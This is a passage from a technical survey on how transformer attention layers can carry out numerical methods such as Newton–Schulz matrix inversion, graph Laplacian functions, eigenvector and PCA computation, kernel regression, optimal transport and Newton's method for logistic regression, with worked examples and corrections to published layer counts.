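The matrix with rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. If X starts as I, the first token is (1, 0, 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 1, 0). The first layer changes the fifth and sixth entries to 0.55 and 0.45. The second layer sets them back to zero and changes the first two entries to 1.45 and −0.45. After seven steps, or 14 layers, the first two entries are 5.499993 and −4.499993, compared with 5.5 and −4.5 in the first column of the true inverse.

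The feed-forward steps do nothing in this construction, and every step uses the same weights. A looped transformer can therefore run it by repeating a block of two layers, without the slowdown that looping causes for gradient descent with Chebyshev steps.

For a symmetric matrix, one layer per step is enough. A linear-attention head multiplies the values by the transposed keys and then by the queries, so values X, keys A and queries X give XAᵀX. If A is symmetric, this is XAX, and the second head can add the missing X in the same layer. The example then needs 7 layers instead of 14. (The same trick works for any matrix if the tokens hold Aᵀ in place of A, since transposing the keys then gives back A.)

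### Constructions with softmax and ReLU

Giannou and colleagues published the first transformer construction for this iteration in 2023. It is a looped transformer with softmax attention that works as a small general-purpose computer, and matrix inversion is one of the programs it can run. The tokens contain the program, a memory and a scratchpad. On each pass through the block, the network reads one instruction, copies the data it needs to the scratchpad, applies a function such as matrix multiplication, writes the result to memory and moves on to the next instruction. Nine layers handle the reading, writing and jumping. The function needs up to four more: two for multiplication, three for subtraction and four for transposing a matrix.

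This design uses 13 layers to run one instruction, not one Newton–Schulz step as both later papers state. Each step takes six instructions: multiply, subtract, transpose, multiply, increase the counter and jump back. One step therefore takes 78 layers in sequence, and the seven steps of the example take 546. Softmax attention can only approximate multiplication, but suitable weights make the final error as small as desired. The design's advantage is that the same block can run other algorithms if the input contains a different program.

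The construction in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses one layer per step. Its attention applies ReLU to the scores and divides by the number of examples, n, instead of using softmax. The matrix to invert is S, the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. Token i holds two vectors, Xx_i and x_i, rather than a row or column of S. Here X is again the current estimate of the inverse.

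In each layer, the key and the value of token i are both Xx_i, and the query of token j is −(n/2)x_j. If the attention were linear, token j would receive

−½ Σ (Xx_i)(Xx_i)ᵀx_j = −½ XSXx_j

because X is symmetric and the sum over the examples produces S. Adding this to Xx_j and doubling the result in the feed-forward step gives (2X − XSX)x_j, which is the next estimate applied to x_j. Two heads make the ReLU attention linear, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The published proof adds the two terms instead of subtracting them, which would give the absolute value of z, but reversing the sign of the second head's values corrects this.

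The complete network has k + 8 layers for k steps. Three of the eight extra layers prepare the starting estimate, and five turn the final estimate into a prediction. Most of these eight layers use the softmax-based operations of Akyürek and colleagues. The weights also depend on n, so they work for prompts of only one length unless the network first counts the examples.

The layers that perform the iteration need every token to draw on all the examples. In a language model, where tokens can draw only on earlier ones, token t would use the sum over the first t examples instead of S. Fu and colleagues expect this partial sum, after rescaling, to approximate S well when there are many more examples than input coordinates, but they do not analyze the error. For the first few tokens, the partial sum is singular and the argument fails.

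### From the inverse to a prediction

In regression, the prediction for the query is x_qᵀS⁻¹b, where b is the sum of the vectors y_i x_i. After k steps, a network uses its estimate X in place of S⁻¹. If the labels are exactly w*ᵀx_i, then b = Sw*, and the prediction differs from the right answer by x_qᵀRw*, where R is the residual. The error is therefore at most the size of R times ‖x_q‖‖w*‖.

Giannou and colleagues need k + 3 layers of width 4m + 3 for k steps, where m is the number of input coordinates:

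- The first layer multiplies the inputs by their own transpose to form S, and writes S into one block and cS, the starting estimate, into another.
- The next k layers each perform one step, since S is symmetric.
- The last two layers multiply the labels, the inputs, the estimate and the query together.

The three additional rows hold the labels, the query and the output. The query's coordinates are spread over the first m tokens, whereas in the gradient-descent construction the query is a token of its own.

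In the regression problem with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and query 3, S is 5, b is 10 and the right answer is 6. With c = 0.02, the starting estimate is 0.1 and the residual is 0.5. The predictions after zero to four steps are 3, 4.5, 5.625, 5.977 and 5.9999. Gradient descent makes the same predictions after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. To get within 0.001 of the answer, this network needs four steps, which take seven layers, whereas gradient descent needed 13 layers.

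Like the step size in gradient descent, the factor c must work for every prompt in the class, so it has to be smaller than 2/β², where β is the largest eigenvalue that S can have. Fu and colleagues set c to exactly 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue. That value doesn't work, because the first step sets the estimate in the corresponding direction to zero, where it stays. Their theorem requires only some positive c, so a smaller one fixes this.

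### Singular matrices

When there are fewer examples than input coordinates, S has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. Many vectors w then fit the examples exactly. For a single example with input (3, 4) and label 10, both (10/3, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) fit. The pseudoinverse of S gives the shortest such vector, which here is (1.2, 1.6).

Newton–Schulz iteration converges to the pseudoinverse if it starts from cS. In a direction where S has eigenvalue zero, the starting estimate is zero, and the update 2X − XSX keeps it at zero. In the other directions the iteration runs as usual, with κ computed from the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Starting from a multiple of the identity would be a mistake, because the estimate in the zero-eigenvalue directions would double at every step and grow a millionfold in 20 steps. This growth wouldn't affect the prediction in exact arithmetic, because b has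 no component in those directions, but with rounding errors it would.

Small nonzero eigenvalues are harder to invert. The pseudoinverse turns an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ into one million, but after any fixed number of steps, the network's estimate for a sufficiently small eigenvalue is still close to zero, as it would be for an eigenvalue of zero. No fixed depth is therefore enough for all matrices, and a guarantee must assume a lower limit on the nonzero eigenvalues.

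Ridge regression avoids this by inverting S + μI for some positive μ, which Giannou and colleagues describe as an easy extension of their construction. All eigenvalues of S + μI are at least μ. If those of S are at most 1 and μ is 0.1, κ is at most 11 for any prompt. But ridge regression also shrinks w, especially in directions where the inputs vary little.

### The cost in storage and precision

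Newton–Schulz iteration must store a whole matrix, because squaring R requires all of R, whereas gradient descent needs to store only a vector, either w itself or one residual per example. Computing R²v from the vector Rv requires applying R again, which is only one more step of gradient descent. For 20-dimensional inputs, the estimate has 400 numbers instead of 20, and the width rises to 83, from 21 in the gradient-descent construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

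Newton–Schulz doesn't necessarily reduce the total work either. On an ordinary computer that has already formed S, a gradient step takes about m² multiplications and a Newton–Schulz step about 2m³. For m = 20 and κ = 10, seven Newton–Schulz steps take 112,000 multiplications and 128 gradient steps take 51,200. Newton–Schulz therefore does about twice the work in about one eighteenth of the steps, which suits a transformer because the multiplications within a layer can run in parallel.

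If A is an m-by-m triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal, squaring gives the exact inverse after finitely many steps, because I − A is triangular with zeros on its diagonal, so its m-th power is zero. Starting from the identity, the iteration inverts a 64-by-64 matrix of this type in six steps, regardless of κ. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) shows that, for such matrices, a single step of the iteration is numerically stable, meaning that rounding adds little error in that step.

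Over many steps and with a large κ, rounding can still prevent convergence. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) applied the iteration to a matrix built from the gradients of a small GPT model. After 42 steps, the residual was about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.079 in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper also used the iteration inside a training method, where more inversion steps made some runs diverge. The count of log κ + log log(1/ε) assumes exact arithmetic, and language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer.

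## Square roots, exponentials and eigenvectors of matrices

Linear attention can invert a matrix in few layers because it multiplies matrices that depend on the input. These multiplications also let it compute other matrix functions. Cheng and colleagues, whose theorem on electrical networks appeared earlier, give weights for computing four quantities from a graph: the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian, the square root of that pseudoinverse, the heat kernel and the eigenvectors.

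### What the Laplacian of a graph is for

If every connection has resistance 1, the Laplacian has each node's number of connections on its diagonal, −1 for each connected pair of nodes and 0 elsewhere. For three nodes in a line, its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). For any Laplacian, a constant vector such as (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0. We write A for the Laplacian below, because L stands for the number of layers.

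All four quantities describe where a node lies in the graph, and neural networks for graph data often receive one of them as an additional input. The pseudoinverse A⁺ gives the effective resistance between nodes i and j, which is A⁺ᵢᵢ + A⁺ⱼⱼ − 2A⁺ᵢⱼ. For the two ends of the line, this is 5/9 + 5/9 + 8/9 = 2, the resistance of two unit resistors in series. Each row of the square root of A⁺ gives the coordinates of a node, and the squared distance between two nodes in these coordinates is their effective resistance.

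The heat kernel e^(−sA) describes how heat spreads through the graph in time s. If the first node of the line starts with one unit of heat, the three nodes have 0.526, 0.317 and 0.158 units at s = 1. Eigenvectors with small nonzero eigenvalues help divide a graph into clusters. In the line, the eigenvector (1, 0, −1) separates one end from the other.

Cheng and colleagues summarize their constructions by the number of layers each needs, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A:

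| Quantity | Method | Layers for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ | Gradient descent | log(1/ε) |
| A⁺ | Product of polynomials | log log(1/ε) |
| Square root of A⁺ | Power series | log(1/ε) |
| e^(−sA) | Power series | log(1/ε) + sλ |
| e^(−sA) | Repeated cubing | log(1/ε) + log(sλ) |
| k eigenvectors | Subspace iteration | (k + 1) × number of rounds |

These counts are orders of growth and omit the condition number κ, which multiplies the count in the first and third rows. In the second row, log κ is added to the count. The published table divides the number of rounds by k in the last row, but the lemma behind it uses k + 1 layers per round, and the table here follows the lemma.

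### One term of a power series per layer

In the slower constructions, each token represents a node and holds that node's row of the incidence matrix B, which has one coordinate per edge and satisfies BBᵀ = A. If this row serves as both key and query, the score of node i for node j is the (i, j) entry of A, so attention multiplies the matrix of values by A. The layers replace the feed-forward step with a linear map applied to each token's old contents, so a layer can erase or rescale contents that the residual connection would otherwise keep unchanged.

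To apply the heat kernel to a vector ψ, the network adds up the series

e^(−sA)ψ = ψ − sAψ + s²A²ψ/2 − s³A³ψ/6 + …

Each token needs two more working coordinates, one for its entry of the current power Aˡψ and one for its entry of the running sum. Each layer adds the current power, scaled by its coefficient, to the sum and multiplies the power by A. The coefficients are part of the weights and differ from layer to layer, so a looped transformer can't run this construction unchanged.

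The series for the square root of A⁺ uses powers of I − δA, where δ = 1/λ. Its coefficients are √δ times 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. For the line of three nodes, δ is 1/3, and four layers give 0.919 at eigenvalue 1, where the correct value is 1.

The weight blocks for the edge coordinates are all multiples of the identity, so Cheng and colleagues also describe a version that replaces each block with a single number. The same weights then work for graphs with any number of edges, and the output does not depend on the order in which the input lists the edges.

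The heat kernel is harder when sλ is large, because the terms grow before they shrink. For sλ = 3 the first five are 1, −3, 4.5, −4.5 and 3.375, although they belong to a series that adds up to e⁻³ = 0.04979. Cheng and colleagues bound the error by

2^(−L + 8sλ + 1)

provided that L is at least 8sλ. An error of 0.001 at sλ = 3 then takes 35 layers. The bound is generous, since 12 layers already give 0.04889, and 12 are enough for every eigenvalue with sλ between 0 and 3.

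Rounding becomes a problem before depth does. At sλ = 30, the largest term is about 8 × 10¹¹ and the answer is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the terms must cancel almost perfectly. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding the largest term alone can introduce an error of about 10⁻⁴.

### Tripling the degree with every layer

If X is a symmetric matrix and Q, K and V are all the identity, linear attention produces XXᵀX = X³. The linear map can subtract the old X, so the layer outputs only X³. A stack of L such layers raises its input to the power 3ᴸ.

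The faster heat kernel uses nothing else. Its input is I − sA/3ᴸ, and its output is

(I − sA/3ᴸ)^(3ᴸ)

This works because (1 − x/N)ᴺ tends to e⁻ˣ as N increases. At sλ = 3, the two constructions compare as follows.

| Layers | Power series | Repeated cubing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.02601 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.04158 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.04703 |
| 5 | 1.375 | 0.04887 |
| 6 | −0.65 | 0.04948 |
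| 12 | 0.04889 | 0.04979 |

Here Cheng and colleagues bound the error by 3^(1−L) · s²λ². At sλ = 3, this bound guarantees an error below 0.001 only with 10 layers, although five already come within 0.00092 of the true value. This bound is loose too, because the proof replaces a factor of e⁻ˣ by 1, where x is s times an eigenvalue. Keeping the factor gives an error of at most x²e⁻ˣ/3ᴸ, which never exceeds 0.55/3ᴸ. Six layers therefore suffice for an error of 0.001 whenever sλ is at most 729. Five are not quite enough for the whole range up to sλ = 3, because the error at x = 2 is 0.0011.

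Each layer triples the degree but only reduces the error to a third, whereas each step of Newton–Schulz iteration doubles the degree and squares the error. The error falls more slowly here because the starting point, 1 − x/N, agrees with e^(−x/N) only to first order, and cubing preserves that mismatch instead of correcting it. A better starting point would reduce the error. If one extra layer first forms I − Y + Y²/2 with Y = sA/27, three cubing layers then give 0.0501 at sλ = 3, which is within 0.001 of e^(−3) after four layers in total.

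### The exponential in plain ReLU networks

The only comparable theorem for computing the exponential without attention needs a much wider network. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia also use the power series, for n-by-n matrices with entries between −M and M. The width of their network grows as K · nᴷ, where K is the number of powers they keep and is at least e · nM, so the width is exponential in nM. For the 3-by-3 matrices in the earlier example, K is 41 and the width is about 10²¹.

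The (i, j) entry of Aᵏ is a sum over all k-step paths from index i to index j. The proof builds a separate piece of network for each path, so the network's size grows exponentially with k. For k = 41 and n = 3, a single entry has 3⁴⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁹. Multiplying by the matrix 40 times in succession gives the same result with 40 × 27 = 1,080 scalar multiplications.

ReLU networks can work this way too. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks and Parametric PDEs* (2019) starts with a ReLU network that approximates the square of a number by adding up ever finer sawtooth functions. The identity xz = ((x + z)² − (x − z)²)/4 turns squares into products, and multiplying two d-by-d matrices the standard way takes d³ products. A network that multiplies two matrices to within error ε has on the order of d³ log(1/ε) weights. The paper uses such networks to invert matrices and describes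 the matrix exponential as a natural extension. Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco (2025), in *A theoretical analysis on the inversion of matrices via Neural Networks*, reduce d³ to about d^2.81 with Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies 2-by-2 blocks with seven products instead of eight. ReLU networks therefore do not require the exponential width that appears in one proof.

Attention still has an advantage because it can multiply parts of the input by each other exactly. A ReLU layer only multiplies the input by fixed weights, so it must approximate these products. For a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix C with entries of absolute value at most 5, all eigenvalues of 15I − C lie between 0 and 30. Since e^C equals e¹⁵ times e^(−(15I − C)), 18 cubing layers of width 3 can compute e^C to within 0.01, compared with a width of 10²¹ in the ReLU theorem.

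That comparison assumes exact arithmetic, which is a strong assumption here. The input to the first layer is I − (15I − C)/3¹⁸, where C changes the diagonal entries by at most about 10⁻⁸. That change is too small to represent near 1 in 32-bit floating point. Adding cubing layers improves the approximation but requires even higher precision.

Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia write that theory for transformers computing matrix functions is lacking, but Cheng and colleagues had already provided some for the exponentials of graph Laplacians.

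### The fast pseudoinverse is Newton–Schulz iteration

For the pseudoinverse, Cheng and colleagues multiply polynomials in a different way. Let P be the matrix that subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries, so that it removes constant vectors and leaves the other eigenvectors of A alone. Put R = P − δA, with δ at most 1/λ. The pseudoinverse is then a geometric series in R, and doubling gives the partial sums quickly. With three factors,

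(I + R)(I + R²)(I + R⁴) = I + R + R² + … + R⁷

and every further factor doubles the number of terms. *Solving parametric partial differential equations with deep rectified quadratic unit neural networks* (2022) uses the same factorization to invert matrices without attention, in a network whose units square their positive inputs.

The transformer stores three n-by-n blocks: the current power of R, the identity, and the estimate Φ, which starts as δP. The keys come from the identity and the queries from the power of R, so attention multiplies the values by that power. Applied to the first block it gives the square, which replaces the old power. Applied to the third it gives ΦR, which the layer adds to Φ. One layer therefore carries out both updates:

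R becomes R², and Φ becomes Φ(I + R)

Newton–Schulz iteration updates its residual and its estimate in the same way. If it starts from δP, its first residual on the non-constant vectors is the same R. Both methods therefore produce the same polynomial in A after every layer, of degree 2ᴸ − 1 after L layers. In the line of three nodes with δ = 1/3, the estimate at eigenvalue 1 is 1 − (2/3)³² = 0.999998 after five layers. (As printed, the lemma starts Φ at δI instead of δP. That would leave an error of δ for constant vectors at any depth.)

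Newton–Schulz iteration recomputes R at each step from A and the current estimate, so later steps can correct rounding errors. The construction of Cheng and colleagues uses A only in the first layer, and after that it just squares a stored copy of R. This difference doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, but with rounding, the construction can't correct an early error in Φ.

### Faster square roots, and the matrix sign

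The table has no comparably fast method for the square root, but the same kind of layer allows one. The network keeps two matrices, starting from Y = δA and Z = P, and updates both:

Y ← (3Y − YZY)/2

Z ← (3Z − ZYZ)/2

This is a standard variant of Newton–Schulz iteration. Y approaches the square root of δA, and Z approaches the square root of its pseudoinverse. Because Y and Z are symmetric and commute, a single linear-attention head can form both triple products in one layer. Multiplying Z by √δ gives the square root of A⁺. In the line of three nodes, the result at eigenvalue 1 is 0.9999 after four layers. The power series reaches 0.919 after four layers and would need about 20 for the same accuracy.

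The matrix sign function replaces every positive eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix with 1 and every negative one with −1. Control engineers use it in stability analysis. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, study it for a different purpose, a method for training neural networks that replaces all the singular values of a matrix with 1. The classical rule for both is

X ← (3X − XXᵀX)/2

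The triple product is again exactly what linear attention computes, so each step could be one layer. (For a matrix that is not symmetric, the rule sets the singular values to 1, which is generally not the same as the matrix sign.)

Small singular values grow slowly because each step of the rule multiplies them by only about 1.5. A singular value of 0.1 takes nine steps to come within 0.001 of 1. Amsel and colleagues let the two coefficients change from step to step and prove that a greedy choice is optimal, where each step uses the polynomial that brings the current range of singular values as close to 1 as possible. For singular values between 0.1 and 1, the largest errors after one to five steps are then 0.61, 0.31, 0.072, 0.0039 and 0.00001, so five layers are enough to come within 0.001 of 1, compared with nine for the fixed rule.

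The proof also gives a small lower bound on depth. Four layers that each replace X with a combination of X and XXᵀX cannot get the error below 0.0039 on that range, whatever the coefficients. The best coefficients differ between layers, as the Chebyshev step sizes for gradient descent differ between steps, so a looped transformer has to use the slower rule.

The logarithm fits the power-series construction, at least for matrices close to the identity. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia give the series

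log A = (A − I) − (A − I)²/2 + (A − I)³/3 − …

which converges when A − I stretches every vector by a factor below 1. The layers would be those of the heat kernel with other coefficients. At an eigenvalue of 0.1, however, an error of 0.001 takes about 50 layers.

### Eigenvectors by subspace iteration

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by A makes the component with the largest eigenvalue dominate. In the line of three nodes, starting from (1, 0, 0) gives (1, −1, 0), (2, −3, 1), (5, −9, 4) and (14, −27, 13). These vectors approach multiples of (1, −2, 1), the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, and each multiplication cuts the relative size of the other component to a third.

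Finding k eigenvectors requires k vectors, but multiplication by the matrix alone would turn them all towards the same eigenvector. Subspace iteration prevents this by making the vectors orthogonal again in every round. Cheng and colleagues also use attention for this orthogonalization. In the linear-attention product VX · (KX)ᵀ · QX, the product of the first two factors contains the dot products between coordinates, summed over all tokens. Each of the k vectors occupies one coordinate of every token, so these are the dot products between the vectors.

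To correct vector i, the layer takes its values from coordinate i and its keys and queries from the later coordinates. With a minus sign in V, it subtracts from vector i its projections onto the later vectors, then rescales the result to length 1. Applied from the last vector to the first, k such layers make all the vectors orthogonal, and one more layer multiplies them by A. Each round therefore takes k + 1 layers, so ten rounds with five eigenvectors take 60. The rescaling runs across the tokens, one coordinate at a time, whereas the layer normalization in ordinary transformers rescales each token separately.

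Cheng and colleagues point out two ways to use fewer layers. The network can multiply by A several times before it orthogonalizes, and k parallel heads could replace the k orthogonalizing layers. With three or more vectors, the parallel heads orthogonalize only approximately, because each correction assumes that the later vectors are already orthogonal to one another.

The network can find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which clustering needs, by multiplying by μI − A instead of A, where μ is at least λ. With μ = 3, the line's eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3 become 3, 2 and 0, which reverses their order.

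Cheng and colleagues give no convergence rate for this construction, because the rate depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. If the two largest are 3 and 2.99, shrinking the unwanted component a thousandfold takes about 2,070 multiplications by A. Cubing layers would shorten this considerably, since seven of them raise A to the power 2,187, but the network would then have to store a whole matrix and keep rescaling it so that its entries neither vanish nor overflow.

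No number of layers is enough to approximate the leading eigenvector of every matrix. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 + t and 1 has (1, 0) as its leading eigenvector when t is slightly positive and (0, 1) when t is slightly negative. A network whose output varies continuously with its input can't reproduce that jump, so a guarantee has to assume a minimum gap between the two largest eigenvalues.

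### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. If the columns of a matrix X are the points minus their mean, these directions are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with the largest eigenvalues. In *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, He, Cao and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer that finds the first k of them, using attention that applies ReLU to the scores. The transformer computes XXᵀ, then starts with a random vector and, τ times, multiplies it by XXᵀ and divides the result by its length. After finding an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, it subtracts λvvᵀ from the matrix and repeats the process to find the next one. The prompt contains the data, the random starting vectors, an identity matrix and blank working space.

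The theorem's layer count is 2τ + 4k + 1, which seems right only for k = 1. The algorithm runs τ iterations for each of the k components in turn, and each iteration appears to take two layers, so the first term should presumably be 2τk. With one component, the method can also sort points into two round clusters in 2τ + 7 layers, by checking which side of the mean each point falls on along the leading direction.

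The bounds are much weaker than those of Cheng and colleagues. The part of the error due to stopping early shrinks like the square root of a parameter ε₀, while τ may grow as log(1/ε₀)/ε₀. Reducing this part of the error tenfold could therefore require more than a hundred times as many layers. The power method itself converges much faster than this when there is a gap between the two largest eigenvalues. If they are 2 and 1, each iteration halves the error, so three or four more iterations reduce it tenfold.

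The theorem's other weak point is the number of attention heads, which can be as large as a constant times λ₁ᵈ/ε², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, d is the dimension of the data and ε here is the accuracy of each approximate operation. With λ₁ = 2, d = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10¹⁰ heads, before multiplying by the constant. He and colleagues attribute the dependence on dimension to the difficulty of approximating functions of many variables with ReLU. The difficulty presumably comes from dividing by the length, the only step that is not a product.

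Some ways to normalize take less computation. Giannou and colleagues write the power method as a program for their looped transformer and normalize only once, at the end. The program finds 1/√S, where S is the squared length of the vector, by repeating x ← x(3 − Sx²)/2. This is a scalar version of the square-root iteration above and needs only multiplication and subtraction. Cheng and colleagues build the rescaling into the layer.

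*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) also has normalization in the architecture, and it counts any vector in the leading subspace as correct. A tie between the two largest eigenvalues is therefore harmless, because either eigenvector or any combination of them is correct. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) analyzes another attention model that recovers the principal component, along with a linear-attention variant.

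## Softmax and ReLU layers: optimal transport, logistic regression and inexact multiplication

The constructions for matrix functions mostly use linear attention, whose output is a polynomial in the input. Softmax attention instead computes a ratio of sums of exponentials, and ReLU computes a piecewise linear function. Some numerical methods consist of ratios like softmax's, so a softmax layer can carry out a step exactly. In methods that multiply numbers, such as Newton–Schulz iteration, softmax and ReLU layers can only approximate the products, so every layer adds error.

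### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the label of a query by averaging the labels of the examples, with more weight on the nearer ones. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth h, example i gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖x_q − x_i‖²/h²). The weights add up to one, so the prediction equals the output of softmax attention with scores −‖x_q − x_i‖²/h² and the labels as values.

Attention scores are dot products, not distances, but the two are closely related:

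−‖x_q − x_i‖² = 2x_iᵀx_q − ‖x_i‖² − ‖x_q‖²

The last term is the same for every example and cancels in the softmax, so one softmax head is enough if each token holds x_i, ‖x_i‖² and y_i. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and h = 1, the scores are 5 and 8, the weights are 0.047 and 0.953, and the prediction is 3.905. The correct answer under the linear rule is 6, which no bandwidth can produce because a weighted average of the labels cannot exceed the largest label, 4.

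*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a five-layer transformer that computes the kernel estimate exactly for every prompt of n examples, starting from tokens that do not contain the squared lengths. The first four layers use ReLU attention, which can form products exactly because ReLU leaves positive dot products unchanged. These layers write the squared distances and the labels into n additional tokens, and a single softmax head in the fifth layer takes the average. The construction uses up to nD heads per layer, where D is the number of input coordinates, and its bound on the weights grows like D⁸n²/h⁸. For three coordinates, 32 examples and h = 0.1, the bound is a constant times about 7 × 10¹⁴.

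Five layers are enough because kernel regression evaluates a formula without iterating. The remaining error is statistical, and more layers don't reduce it. For functions with bounded slope on a two-dimensional surface, the squared error with n examples falls roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many.

Shen and colleagues also trained transformers on functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with the Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 examples and 0.67 with 32. This is weak evidence for the five-layer construction in particular, because all points on a sphere have the same length, which makes softmax attention with plain dot products a Gaussian kernel. The network can do this without computing squared distances.

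### A softmax layer for optimal transport

Optimal transport, in its simplest form, pairs up two sets of n points, x₁, …, x_n and y₁, …, y_n, to minimize the sum of the squared distances within pairs. Sorting is a special case, because if the x's are the numbers in a list and the y's are 1, 2, …, n, the best pairing sends the smallest number to 1, the next to 2, and so on.

A standard approximation allows each point to spread its weight over several partners and adds an entropy term, of strength τ, that favours spreading. The solution then always has the form

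M_ij = exp((u_i + v_j − ‖x_i − y_j‖²)/τ − 1)

with one number u_i for each x and one number v_j for each y. What remains is to find the 2n numbers for which every row and every column of M adds up to 1/n. They minimize a convex function, the dual objective, whose derivative with respect to u_i is the sum of row i minus 1/n. Gradient descent therefore lowers u_i when the row sum is too large and raises it when the sum is too small, and treats v_j and the columns in the same way.

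Daneshmand (2024) proves in *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers* that one layer with two softmax heads can take such a step. Token i holds x_i, y_i and nine further coordinates: the squared lengths of x_i and y_i, four constants, the current u_i and v_i, and a place for the output. If the points have d coordinates, the width is 2d + 9. One extra token follows the n ordinary ones.

The first head updates u. For token i, the score of token j is the exponent of M_ij, which is a sum of products of stored coordinates, and the score of the extra token is 0. After exponentiation these become M_ij and 1. The values are −1 for the ordinary tokens and 1/n for the extra one, so the head, scaled by γ, adds this to u_i:

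−γ · (Σ_j M_ij − 1/n) / (Σ_j M_ij + 1)

The numerator is the gradient. The denominator comes from the softmax and gives each coordinate its own step size, γ/(Σ_j M_ij + 1), which shortens the step where the exponentials are large. The second head updates v in the same way, using the column sums. The feed-forward steps leave these updates unchanged.

The number n enters only through the value 1/n in the prompt, so the same weights implement a gradient step for any number of points. The extra coordinates in the prompt also seem to matter for training. When Daneshmand trained 20-layer networks to sort, a network whose tokens held only x_i, y_i and an output slot found a much worse matching than one with the full prompt.

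The published weights appear to need a small correction. The heads also change the extra token's u and v entries, which would move its score away from 0 from the second layer on. Resetting both entries to zero in a feed-forward step would keep the construction exact.

### How many layers transport needs

The entropy term causes an error that depth can't remove. To sort the list (1, 0), the network pairs its entries with 0 and 1. At the exact optimum with τ = 0.5, each entry has 0.881 of its weight on the right partner and 0.119 on the wrong one, so the sorted list comes out as (0.119, 0.881). Lowering τ to 0.1 reduces the weight on the wrong partner to 0.00005, but a smaller τ makes the optimization harder.

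The convergence theorem measures how far the row and column scalings in M are from the right ones, as the logarithm of the largest factor by which they are out of proportion. Constants aside, Daneshmand bounds this error by

n^(3/2) / √L

after L layers. Halving the bound takes four times as many layers. For 100 points, n^(3/2) is 1,000, so a bound of 1, which still allows the scalings to be off by a factor of 2.7, takes about a million layers. A bound of 0.1 takes a hundred million.

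One of the constants also grows exponentially in 1/τ. The theorem applies only when L is at least 64n³ times another factor exponential in 1/τ, and 64n³ alone is 64 million for 100 points. The theorem bounds the error at the best layer up to L, which may not be the last one. It also assumes a value of γ that shrinks as n grows, so although a single network can take gradient steps for every n, the stated rate does not hold for every n with the same weights. The proof of one lemma ends with a factor of about n², but the lemma has 3n. Carrying n² through would change the bound to n²/√L and increase the million layers to a hundred million.

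In practice the network is far more accurate than the theorem's bound. With τ = 0.005, γ = 0.01 and 2,000 layers, Daneshmand gave it the list (0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0) and got back (0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73). The same weights sorted a list of eight numbers with a largest error of 0.035. For the list of four, one of the constants in the bound exceeds 10⁴⁸, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this depth. The exact optimum would sort these four numbers to within about a millionth, so the error of 0.02 comes mainly from having too few layers, not from the entropy term.

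The usual algorithm for this problem, Sinkhorn's method, alternately rescales the rows and columns to the required sums, and its error falls by a constant factor each round. Daneshmand notes that it needs only order log(1/ε) rounds, while the theorem uses order 1/ε² layers, but that attention layers can't carry it out directly. Sinkhorn's method updates u_i by the logarithm of a row sum, which softmax does not compute. A feed-forward step could approximate that logarithm from the weight on the extra token, 1/(Σ_j M_ij + 1), so the slow rate may come from this construction and its analysis rather than from a limit of softmax transformers.

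### Newton's method for logistic regression

In logistic regression the labels are +1 or −1, and the task is to find the vector w that minimizes

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i wᵀx_i)) + (μ/2)‖w‖²

The second term, with μ > 0, keeps w from growing without limit. Unlike least squares, this problem has no closed-form solution. Newton's method repeatedly changes w by −s·H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives and s is a step length. Giannou and colleagues use s = 1/(1 + ν), where

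ν = √(gᵀH⁻¹g) / (2√μ)

measures how far w still is from the minimum.

While ν is at least 1/6, each step of the method lowers the loss by at least 0.04μ. Once ν is below 1/6, each step reduces it to at most 3ν², apart from approximation errors. Starting from 1/6, this bound falls to 0.083, 0.021, 0.0013, 0.000005 and 8 × 10⁻¹¹ over five steps. The number of steps is therefore a constant plus a term of order log log(1/ε).

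That constant can be large. At w = 0 the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, so with μ = 0.1 the first phase could last up to 0.693/(0.4 × 0.01), or about 173 steps, compared with five for the second. Newton's method usually needs far fewer steps, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Each step takes 11 + 2k layers, of which 2k invert H by k steps of Newton–Schulz iteration. The other 11 work as follows:

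- Four layers compute the weight p_i(1 − p_i) of each example, where p_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i wᵀx_i)), and assemble H from the weighted examples.
- Three layers compute p_i, multiply it by the label and form the gradient.
- Four layers compute the direction H⁻¹g and the step length, and update w.

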